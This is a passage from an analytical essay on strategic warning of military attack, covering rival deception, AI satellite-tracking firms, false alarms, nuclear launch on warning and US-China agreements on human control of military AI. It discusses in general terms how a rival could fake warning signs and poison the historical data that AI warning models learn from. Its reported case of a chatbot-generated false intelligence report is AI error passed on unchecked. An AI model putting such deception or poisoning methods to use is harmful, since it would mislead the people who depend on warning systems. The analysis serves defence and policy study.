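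Culver (2022), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that there would be reliable indications if China were planning a war. He was referring to full mobilisation for a major conflict, which is hard to disguise as training. Koo was concerned about the final step from an exercise to an attack. Taiwan could have months of strategic warning that China was preparing and still have very little tactical warning of the day of the attack.

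### A rival that hides and fakes

A rival can also make the evidence of its preparations less convincing without changing the preparations themselves. Suppose the probability of attack is normally 0.02, and a sign such as fuel trucks gathering at a port is ten times as likely before an attack as at other times. When the sign appears, the probability rises to 0.17, which is above the 0.1 needed to justify mobilising. Now suppose the rival fakes the sign in quiet periods, so that analysts see it twice as often when no attack is coming. The sign is then only five times as likely before an attack, so the probability rises to 0.09, which is below the threshold, and the state doesn't mobilise.

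The rival has hidden nothing, and the evidence arrives as early as before. Getting it six hours sooner would make no difference, because it would still be too weak to act on. But if analysts could identify and discard half the fakes, the probability would reach 0.12 and the state would mobilise. Against a rival that is good at faking evidence, a government may gain more from checking it better than from collecting it earlier.

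Egypt created this kind of doubt in 1973 with real troops and annual exercises. AI makes some kinds of doubt much easier to create. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned in 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He expected this to weaken the country's ability to unite to deter or resist an attack. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, his own staff had played tricks on him with AI, and he thought outsiders probably couldn't have told the difference. A US counter-intelligence official told Defense One that AI had "made deception scalable" and that every source would become more suspect.

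Bradley also expected rivals to use AI agents to get into military databases and alter them. That would be worse than a fake video, because the defender's own software would then work from false records. But the article's examples mostly concern propaganda, and in none of them did AI fakes delay a military warning. Bradley's expectation is informed, but there is little public evidence so far to test it.

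Balakrishnan and colleagues call finding "intentionally hidden, poisoned, or corrupted data" a critical challenge for the first phase of their proposed programme. If a rival spends years before a crisis making harmless troop movements look like preparations for war, a model trained on that record will learn to ignore the signs of such preparations.

Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the risks. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. Joel Brenner (2026), who once ran US counterintelligence policy, uses this example in *Myth of the AI Oracle* to argue that a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. An attacker who knows what such a system has learned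 can choose something new.

Brenner still thinks gaining hours or days of warning is valuable. He objects to the hope that AI will end surprise, because governments will keep adjusting to each other's moves and their AI systems will compete too.

Better planning may also help a deceiver. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes moves that look attractive at first and turn out badly only several steps later. A side whose software can plan further ahead could set traps that its opponent can't see. For example, it might stage a threat in the north so that the defender moves its reserves there, away from the real attack. The defender would have early warning, but responding to it would make things worse. This argument is theoretical, but it identifies a risk that grows when one side falls behind in AI and that more lead time wouldn't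 remove.

### A rival that watches the defender

The public got its first detailed look at AI companies tracking American forces when the war with Iran began in February 2026. Posts on Chinese and Western social media showed equipment at US bases, the movements of carrier groups and the aircraft assembling for the strikes. Much of this material came from young Chinese firms that use AI to analyse satellite images, flight signals and shipping data.

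The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* describes two such firms, both based in Hangzhou. Images credited to MizarVision, founded in 2021, showed two carrier groups in transit and the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The company claims to have tracked the American build-up before the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance", and to be able to follow the transport of US medium-range missiles in Asia in real time. The other firm, Jing'an Technology, said that within a few days around the start of February it had locked onto more than 100 US warships and recorded over 100,000 movements. It also published, then deleted, what it called a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers.

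US officials and former intelligence analysts doubted that the firms could break into the communications of stealth aircraft. Someone in China's private defence industry who knows MizarVision's platform said the firm analyses publicly available Western images and has no real-time access to American imaging sources. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspected that Chinese intelligence was under pressure and that the firms' publicity was one response to it. The claims about counting ships and aircraft are easier to believe because the firms published images of both.

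A state can track a build-up without knowing what it is for. The operation to capture Maduro surprised the Chinese government, and analysts took this as a sign that the firms were overstating their abilities. Alternatively, MizarVision may have seen the ships gathering months ahead without anyone in Beijing learning when, or whether, the United States would act. As an essay in Small Wars Journal puts it, "visibility is not the same as understanding". In either case, the images would have given China little extra warning time.

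Images of where aircraft are parked can still help someone attack them. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the US government sanctioned three Chinese firms on 8 May 2026: MizarVision for publishing images of American military activity, and The Earth Eye and Chang Guang over satellite images for Iran. Army Recognition's *Iran uses Chinese AI satellite imagery to target U.S. bases* cites an ABC report that US intelligence believed Iran was using MizarVision's data to aim missiles and drones. Other officials and experts were less sure that the products posed a real threat.

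MizarVision's images included the Prince Sultan base in Saudi Arabia. An Iranian missile and drone attack there on 27 March damaged an American E-3 radar aircraft, according to The Space Review. This doesn't show that MizarVision's pictures guided the attack. Iran could get images elsewhere, and The Washington Post reported that Russia was giving it targeting information. The company's pre-war count of aircraft would also have been about a month old by then.

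A defender can lose the benefit of early warning if its rival is watching. Of the 48 hours in the illustrative example, checking and deciding take 6 and the visible call-up takes 42. Suppose the rival notices the call-up after 12 hours and can attack 24 hours later. The army then has 36 hours from the start of the call-up, six fewer than it needs. Raising the mean lead time from 60 hours to 84 wouldn't help, because the timing of the rival's attack now depends on when the call-up begins. If the rival took 24 hours to notice, the army would finish with six hours to spare.

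A rival that attacks early must do so before it has finished preparing, so many would prefer to wait or give up. But when a rival is both watchful and able to attack early, the defender has to hide its call-up for longer or finish it sooner. Hiding it may be difficult. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could work out secrets from unprotected information, and they quote Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, who worries about enemies finding American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations".

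Governments can respond by moving their forces or by limiting what others can see. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said "ultimately we move things around" when asked about rivals sharing intelligence with Iran. His government also asked satellite companies to limit the images they released. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that Planet Labs told customers it was acting at the government's request, while another company, Vantor, had begun limiting images earlier and attributed this to its own policies.

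Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the limits on commercial satellite images worked, because Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places. Journalists and aid organisations lost a way to check the warring sides' claims. The limits could also reduce warning for smaller countries that have no spy satellites and depend on commercial images.

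### Shortening the response instead

When a rival has cut the mean lead time to 24 hours, the illustrative state can try to regain the lost time or respond faster. If it cuts its response time from 48 hours to 24, the average margin returns to zero. Mobilisation then finishes in time in half of all attacks, and the total worth of warning rises from zero to 24. Six more hours of warning would again be worth 11.5, so a faster response makes further warning worth seeking.

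AI can provide only part of such a cut. Software that takes five hours off checking and deciding saves 4.8 per attack when the mean lead time is 60 hours and 9.7 when it is 48, so its value at first rises as the rival improves. When the mean is 24 hours, the software saves nothing, because an army that needs 43 hours would still finish in time in only about 6% of attacks. The rest has to come from keeping equipment where the troops will need it, moving units closer to the front and practising.

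Taiwan is doing some of this. In June 2026 its forces held a five-day Immediate Combat Readiness Exercise. *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* (Chung, 2026) describes it as a test of whether units could prepare and deploy quickly once ordered. Army, navy and air force units occupied tactical positions and practised protecting important infrastructure. Officials said the exercise was needed because China's constant operations would leave them less time to respond. The published account doesn't report how quickly the units moved, so outsiders can't tell how much time the practice saved.

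Faster intelligence can help people who are already in position. Bradley said closely coordinated intelligence made it possible to rescue a downed F-15 pilot behind enemy lines in April 2026. An intelligence official described a shared picture that combines dozens or thousands of data sources and updates every 15 minutes. A rescue team can use such an update immediately, unlike an army that is still calling up reservists.

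The deception that Bradley fears would use up some of the time AI saves, because people would have to spend longer checking whether a report was genuine. Five extra hours of checking would cancel the whole saving in the example. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 raised a related concern, that people wouldn't be able to keep up with the targets AI produced (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A commander can skip the checking to save time, but will then make more mistakes.

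### When to pay for forces that survive surprise

A state can also spend money to reduce its losses when warning fails. It can disperse aircraft across many airfields, put them in hardened shelters or keep some troops permanently ready to fight. Suppose the illustrative state could buy either six more hours of warning or hardened bases for the same price. Hardening would cut the loss from an attack on an unprepared army from 100 to 70 and leave the loss for a mobilised army at 40.

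| Mean lead time (hours) | Saved by six more hours | Saved by hardening |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 48 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| 24 | 0 | 30.0 |

*Illustrative example. Savings are per attack and allow for the state's choice not to mobilise at a mean of 24 hours.*

Hardening helps only when the attack arrives before the army is ready, so it is worth little to a state with long warning. It is a better purchase than extra warning when the mean warning time is below about 55 hours. This is true even at 48 hours, where extra warning is near its most valuable. A government could therefore do better to spend its money on hardening even if an extra hour of warning has become more valuable.

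Hardening bases and buying more warning also reduce each other's value. Once the bases are hardened, mobilising in time saves 30 instead of 60, so extra hours are worth about half as much. A state that plans to do both should value extra warning as if its bases were already hardened, or it will pay too much for it.

Protection against surprise also helps when the rival is good at deception, because a hardened shelter works whether or not anyone believed the warning, and faked satellite images don't weaken it. Dispersal is less dependable against a rival with AI. Aircraft on scattered airfields are safe only until the rival finds them, so they have to move again before it can process new images and aim. One move might have been enough when images took days to reach the people choosing targets, but if they take an hour, the aircraft may have to keep moving, which wears out crews and machines.

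Standing readiness is the most direct answer to an attack without warning, but it costs money every day. If the chance of attack is 2% a year, an army that was always mobilised would prevent an average loss of at most 1.2 a year. Mobilising once costs 6, so keeping the whole army mobilised would always cost more than it saved in this example. A small force at the border might be worth its cost if it could hold on until the reserves arrived. By the same arithmetic, the shelters would be worth up to 0.6 a year at a mean lead time of 24 hours, but only about 0.1 at 60 hours.

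The BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, presents a strong version of the case against relying on warning. It argues that a tactical alert no longer gives enough time to prepare a border's defence against an attacker who masses forces quickly, hides them and tries to win something decisive within 24 to 72 hours. In the example, a state facing such an attack would have a mean lead time of 24 hours or less. The argument holds for that state, but it wouldn't hold for one whose rival has to cross a sea or bring reserves from far away.

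Planning for surprise has some historical support. INSS's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* counts about a dozen 20th-century wars that began with surprise attacks on unprepared defenders, with extremely severe consequences at least in the short term. The count covers only cases in which surprise worked, so it doesn't measure how often warning prevented it, but it is evidence that even a defender with good intelligence shouldn't assume the chance of surprise is zero.

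Aircraft shelters and standing troops can't replace some benefits of warning, such as time to evacuate border towns and time for diplomats to settle a dispute. Warning can also be very cheap, for example when software clears a backlog of images that an agency already owns, and even a state with hardened bases should want that kind of warning.

### Whether better detection deters attack

The analysis so far assumes that the rival attacks regardless of its chance of achieving surprise. If it would attack only when it expected to succeed, better detection could prevent the war, and extra warning would be worth much more than the table suggests.

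Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020), in *Deterrence by Detection*, proposed using this effect against China and Russia. They feared that either country could seize allied territory before the United States had time to respond, and that the seizure would be difficult to reverse. They recommended a network of existing long-endurance drones to watch important areas of the Western Pacific and Eastern Europe continuously and in real time. The proposal assumes that countries are less likely to attack opportunistically when they know that others are watching (Host, 2020).

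In the illustrative example, suppose that the rival gains 30 if its attack comes before the army has mobilised and loses 20 if it comes after. The rival should then attack only if the chance that mobilisation finishes in time is below 60%. At a mean lead time of 48 hours, the chance is 50% and the rival attacks. Six more hours raise the chance to 69%, so the rival does not attack and the state avoids its whole expected loss of 76. If the rival had attacked anyway, the extra six hours would have saved only 11.5.

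This is the strongest support for the claim that warning matters more when rivals have AI, but it too applies only near a threshold. Six more hours of warning deter this rival only if the mean lead time is already between about 45 and 51 hours. If the lead time is longer, the rival is already deterred, and if it is shorter, the rival attacks despite the extra six hours. A state with a mean lead time of 24 hours would need another 27 to deter the rival.

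Deterrence also depends on what the rival thinks the state will do with a warning. If the rival expects the state to believe only half of its warnings, the chance of meeting a mobilised army can never exceed 50%, and no amount of lead time will deter an attack. Emily Harding similarly argued in a December 2021 essay for CSIS, a Washington research institute, that deterrence by detection lacked both the technical capability and a credible will to respond. AI may since have weakened her technical objection by making it easier to watch large areas, but it doesn't make a government more willing to act, as the months before the invasion of Ukraine showed.

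When both sides can monitor each other well, each can also check that the other isn't preparing to attack. Pruet and colleagues argue that poor awareness can make a state fear threats and consider preemption, and that a state may be less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond to an AI-based threat. On this view, a defender could benefit from its rival's investment in AI if the rival used it to confirm that the defender's army was still in barracks. But the same sensors would also show a mobilisation sooner, which might speed up a crisis.

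Pruet and colleagues add that better awareness can encourage "adventurism" if it convinces a government that it can win. A rival that can see which bases are empty and which aircraft are in for repair may be more willing to attack than one that has to guess. Whether better detection deters therefore depends partly on what it reveals. A strong, well-protected force has more to gain from being visible than one that relies on its enemy not knowing its weaknesses.

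The deterrent effect should be greatest for large invasions, which are hard to hide because they take many ships and troops. It is weaker for smaller attacks such as raids, ambushes and cyberattacks, which CSIS's *The Challenge of Military Surprise in an Open World* lists as still able to surprise. A rival that can no longer hide an invasion may turn to these attacks instead, and sensors that count ships in a harbour will give little warning of them.

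## What do false alarms cost when there is less time to check them?

An attack that needs little preparation leaves the defender less time to check whether the warning is true and to respond. In the illustrative example, a false alarm has so far meant a loss of 6, from one wasted mobilisation. A state with less time to check warnings will mobilise needlessly more often, and if it responds to warnings by firing missiles, a mistake could do far more harm.

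### What one alarm means

Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. A detector sounds on 99% of the days with an attack and on 1% of the days without one. When it sounds, the chance of an attack follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01.

Over a million days, this very accurate detector would catch 99 of the 100 attacks, but it would also sound on about 10,000 quiet days. An alarm therefore means only about a 1% chance of attack.

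A second detector of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, would confirm 98 of the 99 true alarms and only about 100 of the 10,000 false ones, so two alarms mean about a 50% chance of attack. A third would leave 97 true alarms and one false one, so three alarms mean about a 99% chance. If the second detector stays silent, the chance of attack drops back to 1 in 10,000.

The illustrative state should mobilise when the probability of attack exceeds 0.1, so it should keep checking after one alarm and mobilise after two.

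These results depend heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 100, a single alarm raises it to 50%. But crises produce more of the unusual activity that sets off detectors. If the false alarm rate also rises from 1% to 5%, a single alarm raises the chance of an attack to only about 17%.

### Checks that share a fault

Detectors that share a satellite, database or software can make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that sets off every detector, and the rest are independent, as before.

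| Detectors sounding | Chance of attack if errors are independent | Chance of attack if one false alarm in ten is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 8% |
| 3 | 99% | 9% |

*Illustrative example. The daily chance of attack is 1 in 10,000.*

When the detectors share a fault, even three alarms don't justify mobilising. The third adds almost nothing, because that detector will repeat most of the false alarms that the first two share. A single check from a source without the fault, such as a scout at the border, would raise the probability from 8% to about 90% if it were as accurate as the detectors.

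A government can easily overlook a fault shared by three warning systems, because their agreement looks like three separate pieces of evidence. AI could make shared faults more common if several agencies feed the same data to the same model. Their reports would then agree even when they were all wrong.

### How many checks fit into the lead time

Each check uses some of the lead time. Suppose that consulting a second detector takes all 6 hours that the illustrative state allows for checking and deciding, and that consulting a third takes another 6. The state's response time is then 48 hours if it mobilises after two alarms and 54 hours if it waits for a third.

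| Mean lead time (hours) | Worth of warning if the state acts on two alarms | Worth of warning if it waits for three |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 47.3 | 52.5 |
| 72 | 46.0 | 48.9 |
| 60 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| 48 | 17.7 | 12.2 |

*Illustrative example. Worth is the loss avoided for each attack that the first detector catches, after paying for every mobilisation, including the false ones.*

Waiting for the third alarm is better when the mean lead time is above about 66 hours, and acting on two is better below that. If a rival cuts the mean from 72 hours to 60, the state should therefore act on two alarms, even though it would mobilise by mistake about a hundred times as often. The share of its mobilisations that are mistakes would rise from about one in a hundred to half.

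A state still shouldn't skip the checks altogether. If it mobilised at every first alarm, it would do so about 100 times for each real attack, spending more than 600 to save at most 60, so it would be better off without a detector.

The table includes only the direct cost of mobilising. Each false mobilisation may also alarm the rival and make the next warning harder to believe.

### How false alarms weaken later warnings

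The best measurement of that last effect comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different shares of false alarms, holding other influences constant. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. The effect held when they measured false alarms over different areas and periods.

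Earlier research had found little evidence of such an effect. The likely explanation is that people ignored warnings, but the study measured casualties and not how people responded. Places with many false alarms might also differ from other places in ways the regression missed.

Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead time had about equally large effects on casualties. They concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. Better forecasts, however, can both reduce false alarms and detect more tornadoes. The national share of false alarms fell during the period, which they estimated reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

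Suppose one false mobilisation makes the illustrative government 10% less likely to respond to the next real warning. At a mean lead time of 60 hours, a timely response prevents an average loss of 50.5, so the lost trust adds an expected loss of about 5 if an attack eventually comes. That nearly doubles the total loss from the false alarm. Governments may react less strongly than households, since they employ people to judge each warning on its merits. They may also react more strongly, because a mobilisation is a far greater burden than a few minutes in a cellar and its critics remember it.

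### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and it came close to causing a clash, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026).

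According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting, the error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

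Four people familiar with the episode told CNN the military planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. One source said the report "almost started a war" and was "entirely false."

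All of this comes from anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. The claim about war is one person's judgement. China might have responded to the boarding of a cargo ship with only a protest.

The second use of AI added no evidence. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers who took it for one would have mistaken the analyst's single unchecked answer for the checked work of several people. Very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so even a chatbot that rarely misidentified cargo would produce mostly false alarms if analysts asked it about enough ships.

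Officials caught the mistake while the boarding party was getting ready. The preparations gave them time to check, although nobody seems to have planned it that way. A military that learns to intercept ships faster will lose this safeguard unless it deliberately replaces it. CNN reported that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

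Other mistakes in recent operations went uncaught. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that on 28 February 2026 a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. According to the full headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession over two decades, so AI was not the only cause.

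People make such mistakes without AI when they have very little time. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes how an American cruiser in the Red Sea fired at two American jets within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed that what the ship's crew took for an incoming missile carried a friendly marking. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the information didn't reach the people firing in time.

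### Nuclear alarms and launch on warning

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a missile from a nearby submarine can take much less. A government that plans to launch on warning has to detect the attack, check that it is real, decide whether to launch and send the order within that time.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no sign of an attack and ended the alert within minutes.

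On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar made American displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. The same fault caused a second alarm three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he distrusted the new system and reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with five missiles. Soviet radars later detected no missiles.

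In all of these cases, people caught the error by checking the alarm against something that didn't share the fault. They could use the sensors in 1979 and 1980 because only the computers had failed, but in 1983 the satellites themselves failed, so the people in charge needed radar, or Petrov's knowledge of how a real attack would look. More screens connected to the same faulty computer would have shown the same false alarm.

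None of these alarms came during a direct confrontation, which made them easier to disbelieve. Tensions were high in 1983, but nobody in Moscow had seen American forces mobilising in the week of the alarm. Four or five alarms that ended well also can't show how often such alarms would end badly.

Suppose that a first alarm comes 25 minutes before impact, that firing takes 10 minutes and that each independent check takes 5. These figures are invented, and the detectors are the ones in the earlier calculation. The government has time for three checks, and if all of them confirm the attack, it can be 99.99% sure before it fires. With 20 minutes' warning, it has time for two checks and can be 99% sure. With 15 minutes, it has time for one and can be at most 50% sure.

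How sure a government needs to be of an attack before it fires early depends on what it would lose by waiting. Suppose firing on a false alarm does 100 units of harm, because it starts a nuclear war. If the attack is real, suppose waiting does 5 extra units of harm, because the attack destroys missiles that the government could have fired. The government should fire early only if the probability of attack exceeds 100/105, or about 95%. If most of its missiles would survive and waiting would do only 0.5 extra units of harm, the threshold rises to 99.5%. If all of them would survive, it has no reason to fire early, however many detectors go off.

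A government with 15 minutes' warning could not reach either threshold, so it should wait for the explosions. Leaders who had spent years preparing to launch on warning might find that hard to accept. The calculation also leaves out one reason to adopt a policy of launching on warning, which is deterrence. A rival that expects its target to fire on warning has less to gain from a first strike, so the policy may deter an attack even when carrying it out would be a mistake. But the rival has to believe the policy is real, and the practices that make it believable, such as quick launch procedures and missiles kept ready, also make a mistaken launch easier.

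### China's warning system and the 90-second estimate

For decades, China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, and kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. It is now building satellites and large radars that would let it fire before incoming warheads land. The US Defense Department calls this "early warning counterstrike" and estimated in its 2025 report on China's military that a warning could reach a Chinese command centre three to four minutes after a launch.

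China's early warning system could calm its leaders by showing them that no attack is coming. But it could also lead them to start a war over a false alarm, such as one caused by sunlight on clouds, a risk they didn't face when they would have waited for explosions before responding. The system's operators, like the Soviet crews in 1983, have had little time to learn its typical faults.

Chinese military researchers worry that AI will shorten the time for nuclear decisions further. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making time "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less".

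This is a forecast by outsiders about a rival's secret procedures, and it is better evidence of what worries Chinese officers than of what American commanders can do. Software could assemble data and draft options in seconds, but a president would still need time to take in a briefing, ask questions and choose.

If the estimate is right, Chinese mobile missiles could not safely stay in one place for as long. China's tactical warning would be no shorter, because it begins when American missiles launch and their flight time would not change. Today, if American sensors find a mobile launcher, the decision takes 15 to 30 minutes and the flight about 30, so a warhead arrives 45 to 60 minutes after detection. With a 90-second decision, it would arrive after about 32 minutes. A launcher that moves every 40 minutes, which would escape today, might not escape then.

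That matters more to China than to the United States or Russia. China has about 620 warheads, while the other two each have around 1,800 deployed, and its deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to hit back. It has spread its forces out to protect them. It has also built about 320 silos, but silos can't move, so the missiles in them depend on hardening, numbers or being launched before they are hit.

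In the calculation above, fear of losing missiles makes waiting more dangerous, so firing early makes sense at a lower probability that the attack is real. If the United States gets better at finding launchers, China could therefore fire on weaker evidence, which would endanger the United States too. This is the reciprocal fear that Schelling described, but here it arises from sensors and software. The danger exists if Chinese leaders believe something like the 90-second figure, even if the figure is wrong.

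### More time to check, or faster action?

Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes several ways AI could help officers verify a nuclear warning. Software can combine satellite, radar and other data faster than people can. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. A system could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor from unusual patterns in its readings. Checking for sensor failure might have helped in 1980, when faulty equipment caused a false alarm.

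The illustrative example suggests that software that speeds up checks could be worth a lot. Suppose that it cuts each check from 6 hours to 1. At a mean lead time of 60 hours, a state that still acts on two alarms can start the call-up earlier, which raises the value of its warning from 38.0 to 42.7. If the state spends one of the five saved hours on a third check, the value rises to 47.5, a further gain about as large as the first.

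The gain disappears if the checks share a fault. There is also no data from a real nuclear attack, so developers have to train their software on test launches, space launches and simulations, and an attack might look different. Agahi adds that a system may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. Petrov's best argument, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, relied on that context. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* also warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. The warning covers conventional sensors and intelligence systems outside the nuclear chain of command, where the ship report originated.

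Dennis Phua, in RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), doubts that leaders will use faster warning to think for longer. He argues that taking a precaution requires less confidence than interpreting what a rival is doing. Leaders who receive a warning sooner may therefore raise readiness or move forces while its meaning is still unclear. The rival reacts to those steps, and the leaders then have to interpret a situation they partly created. Phua presents this as a risk and offers no case in which AI caused it.

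His concern has some basis in American policy. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy to make the military "AI-first", with software supporting everything from campaign planning to strikes. He promised to remove bureaucratic barriers, some of which may be checks. During the Iran war, AI greatly reduced the time needed to select targets. Shen Yi of Fudan University, cited in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), concluded from the ship case that AI's advantages become risks when speed takes precedence over verification. Feng's article appeared in Chinese state media, which have an interest in highlighting American mistakes, but CNN's account is consistent with Shen's point.

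Whether saved time is used for checking probably depends on what sets the deadline. A government facing incoming missiles gains nothing by firing ten minutes earlier than it has to, so it can spend every minute that software saves checking the warning. A commander hunting a mobile launcher or a moving ship may lose the target by waiting, so he tends to use the saved time to act sooner. The same American software that gives a president longer to check a warning may also help find Chinese launchers faster, and Chinese planners have to prepare for that second use.

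Phua suggests sorting responses before a crisis by asking whether each one is visible to others, is reversible, creates commitments that are hard to undo, and narrows later options. An internal alert passes all four tests and could follow a single alarm. Boarding a foreign ship fails most of them and should wait for evidence from a second source that did not come through the same chatbot.

### Human control after Shenzhen

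Governments can also make agreements that protect the time to check alarms. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi went somewhat further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

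Bessent's statement covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones, but it comes from an interview, not a published text. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Bessent's wording also sets no minimum time for human review. A president who approved a recommendation within 90 seconds would be involved, just as the analyst, the planners and the boarding party were in the ship case. To protect checking, a rule would have to specify what the human must see and from how many independent sources.

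Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words their countries had already used, with Britain and France, in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which could be useful, but the declaration sets no date or agenda for it. The full text doesn't mention AI, warning systems or launch on warning.

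### Launch notices, hotlines and shared data

A state that announces a missile test beforehand gives others an innocent explanation when their sensors detect it, but only if the notice reaches the people watching the sensors. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the crews.

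On 6 July 2026, China test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine into the Pacific. State Department official Victoria Nibarger said China had failed to warn every country that might be affected and had given the others "only two hours' notice at best", according to *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). China replied that it had notified the United States and others and had acted responsibly. Two hours may be enough for a government with a round-the-clock warning centre, but Norway's experience suggests that it would be too little for others.

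In August, the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and space rockets. The notice would include the class of missile, planned time, launch area and direction, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*美國及另外40國呼籲對發射彈道導彈進行提前通報*, 2026). China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected criticism over missile test notification as "political manipulation" and objected that Washington was citing a voluntary commitment, the Hague Code (CGTN, *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification*, 2026).

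The Global Times editorial *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026) suggested that the real purpose of a longer notice period was to probe China's military secrets. This concern has some merit, since a day's notice gives other countries time to move ships and aircraft to where they can record the test. But longer notice would expose China only during tests it chooses to hold, while a mistaken reaction to one could be disastrous. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other 24 hours' notice of launches, when both were just as anxious to protect their secrets.

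A hotline lets a government ask the other side about a warning while it is still checking it. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The memorandum was not yet finished, and the Shenzhen declaration doesn't mention it. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the visit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups that came out of it.

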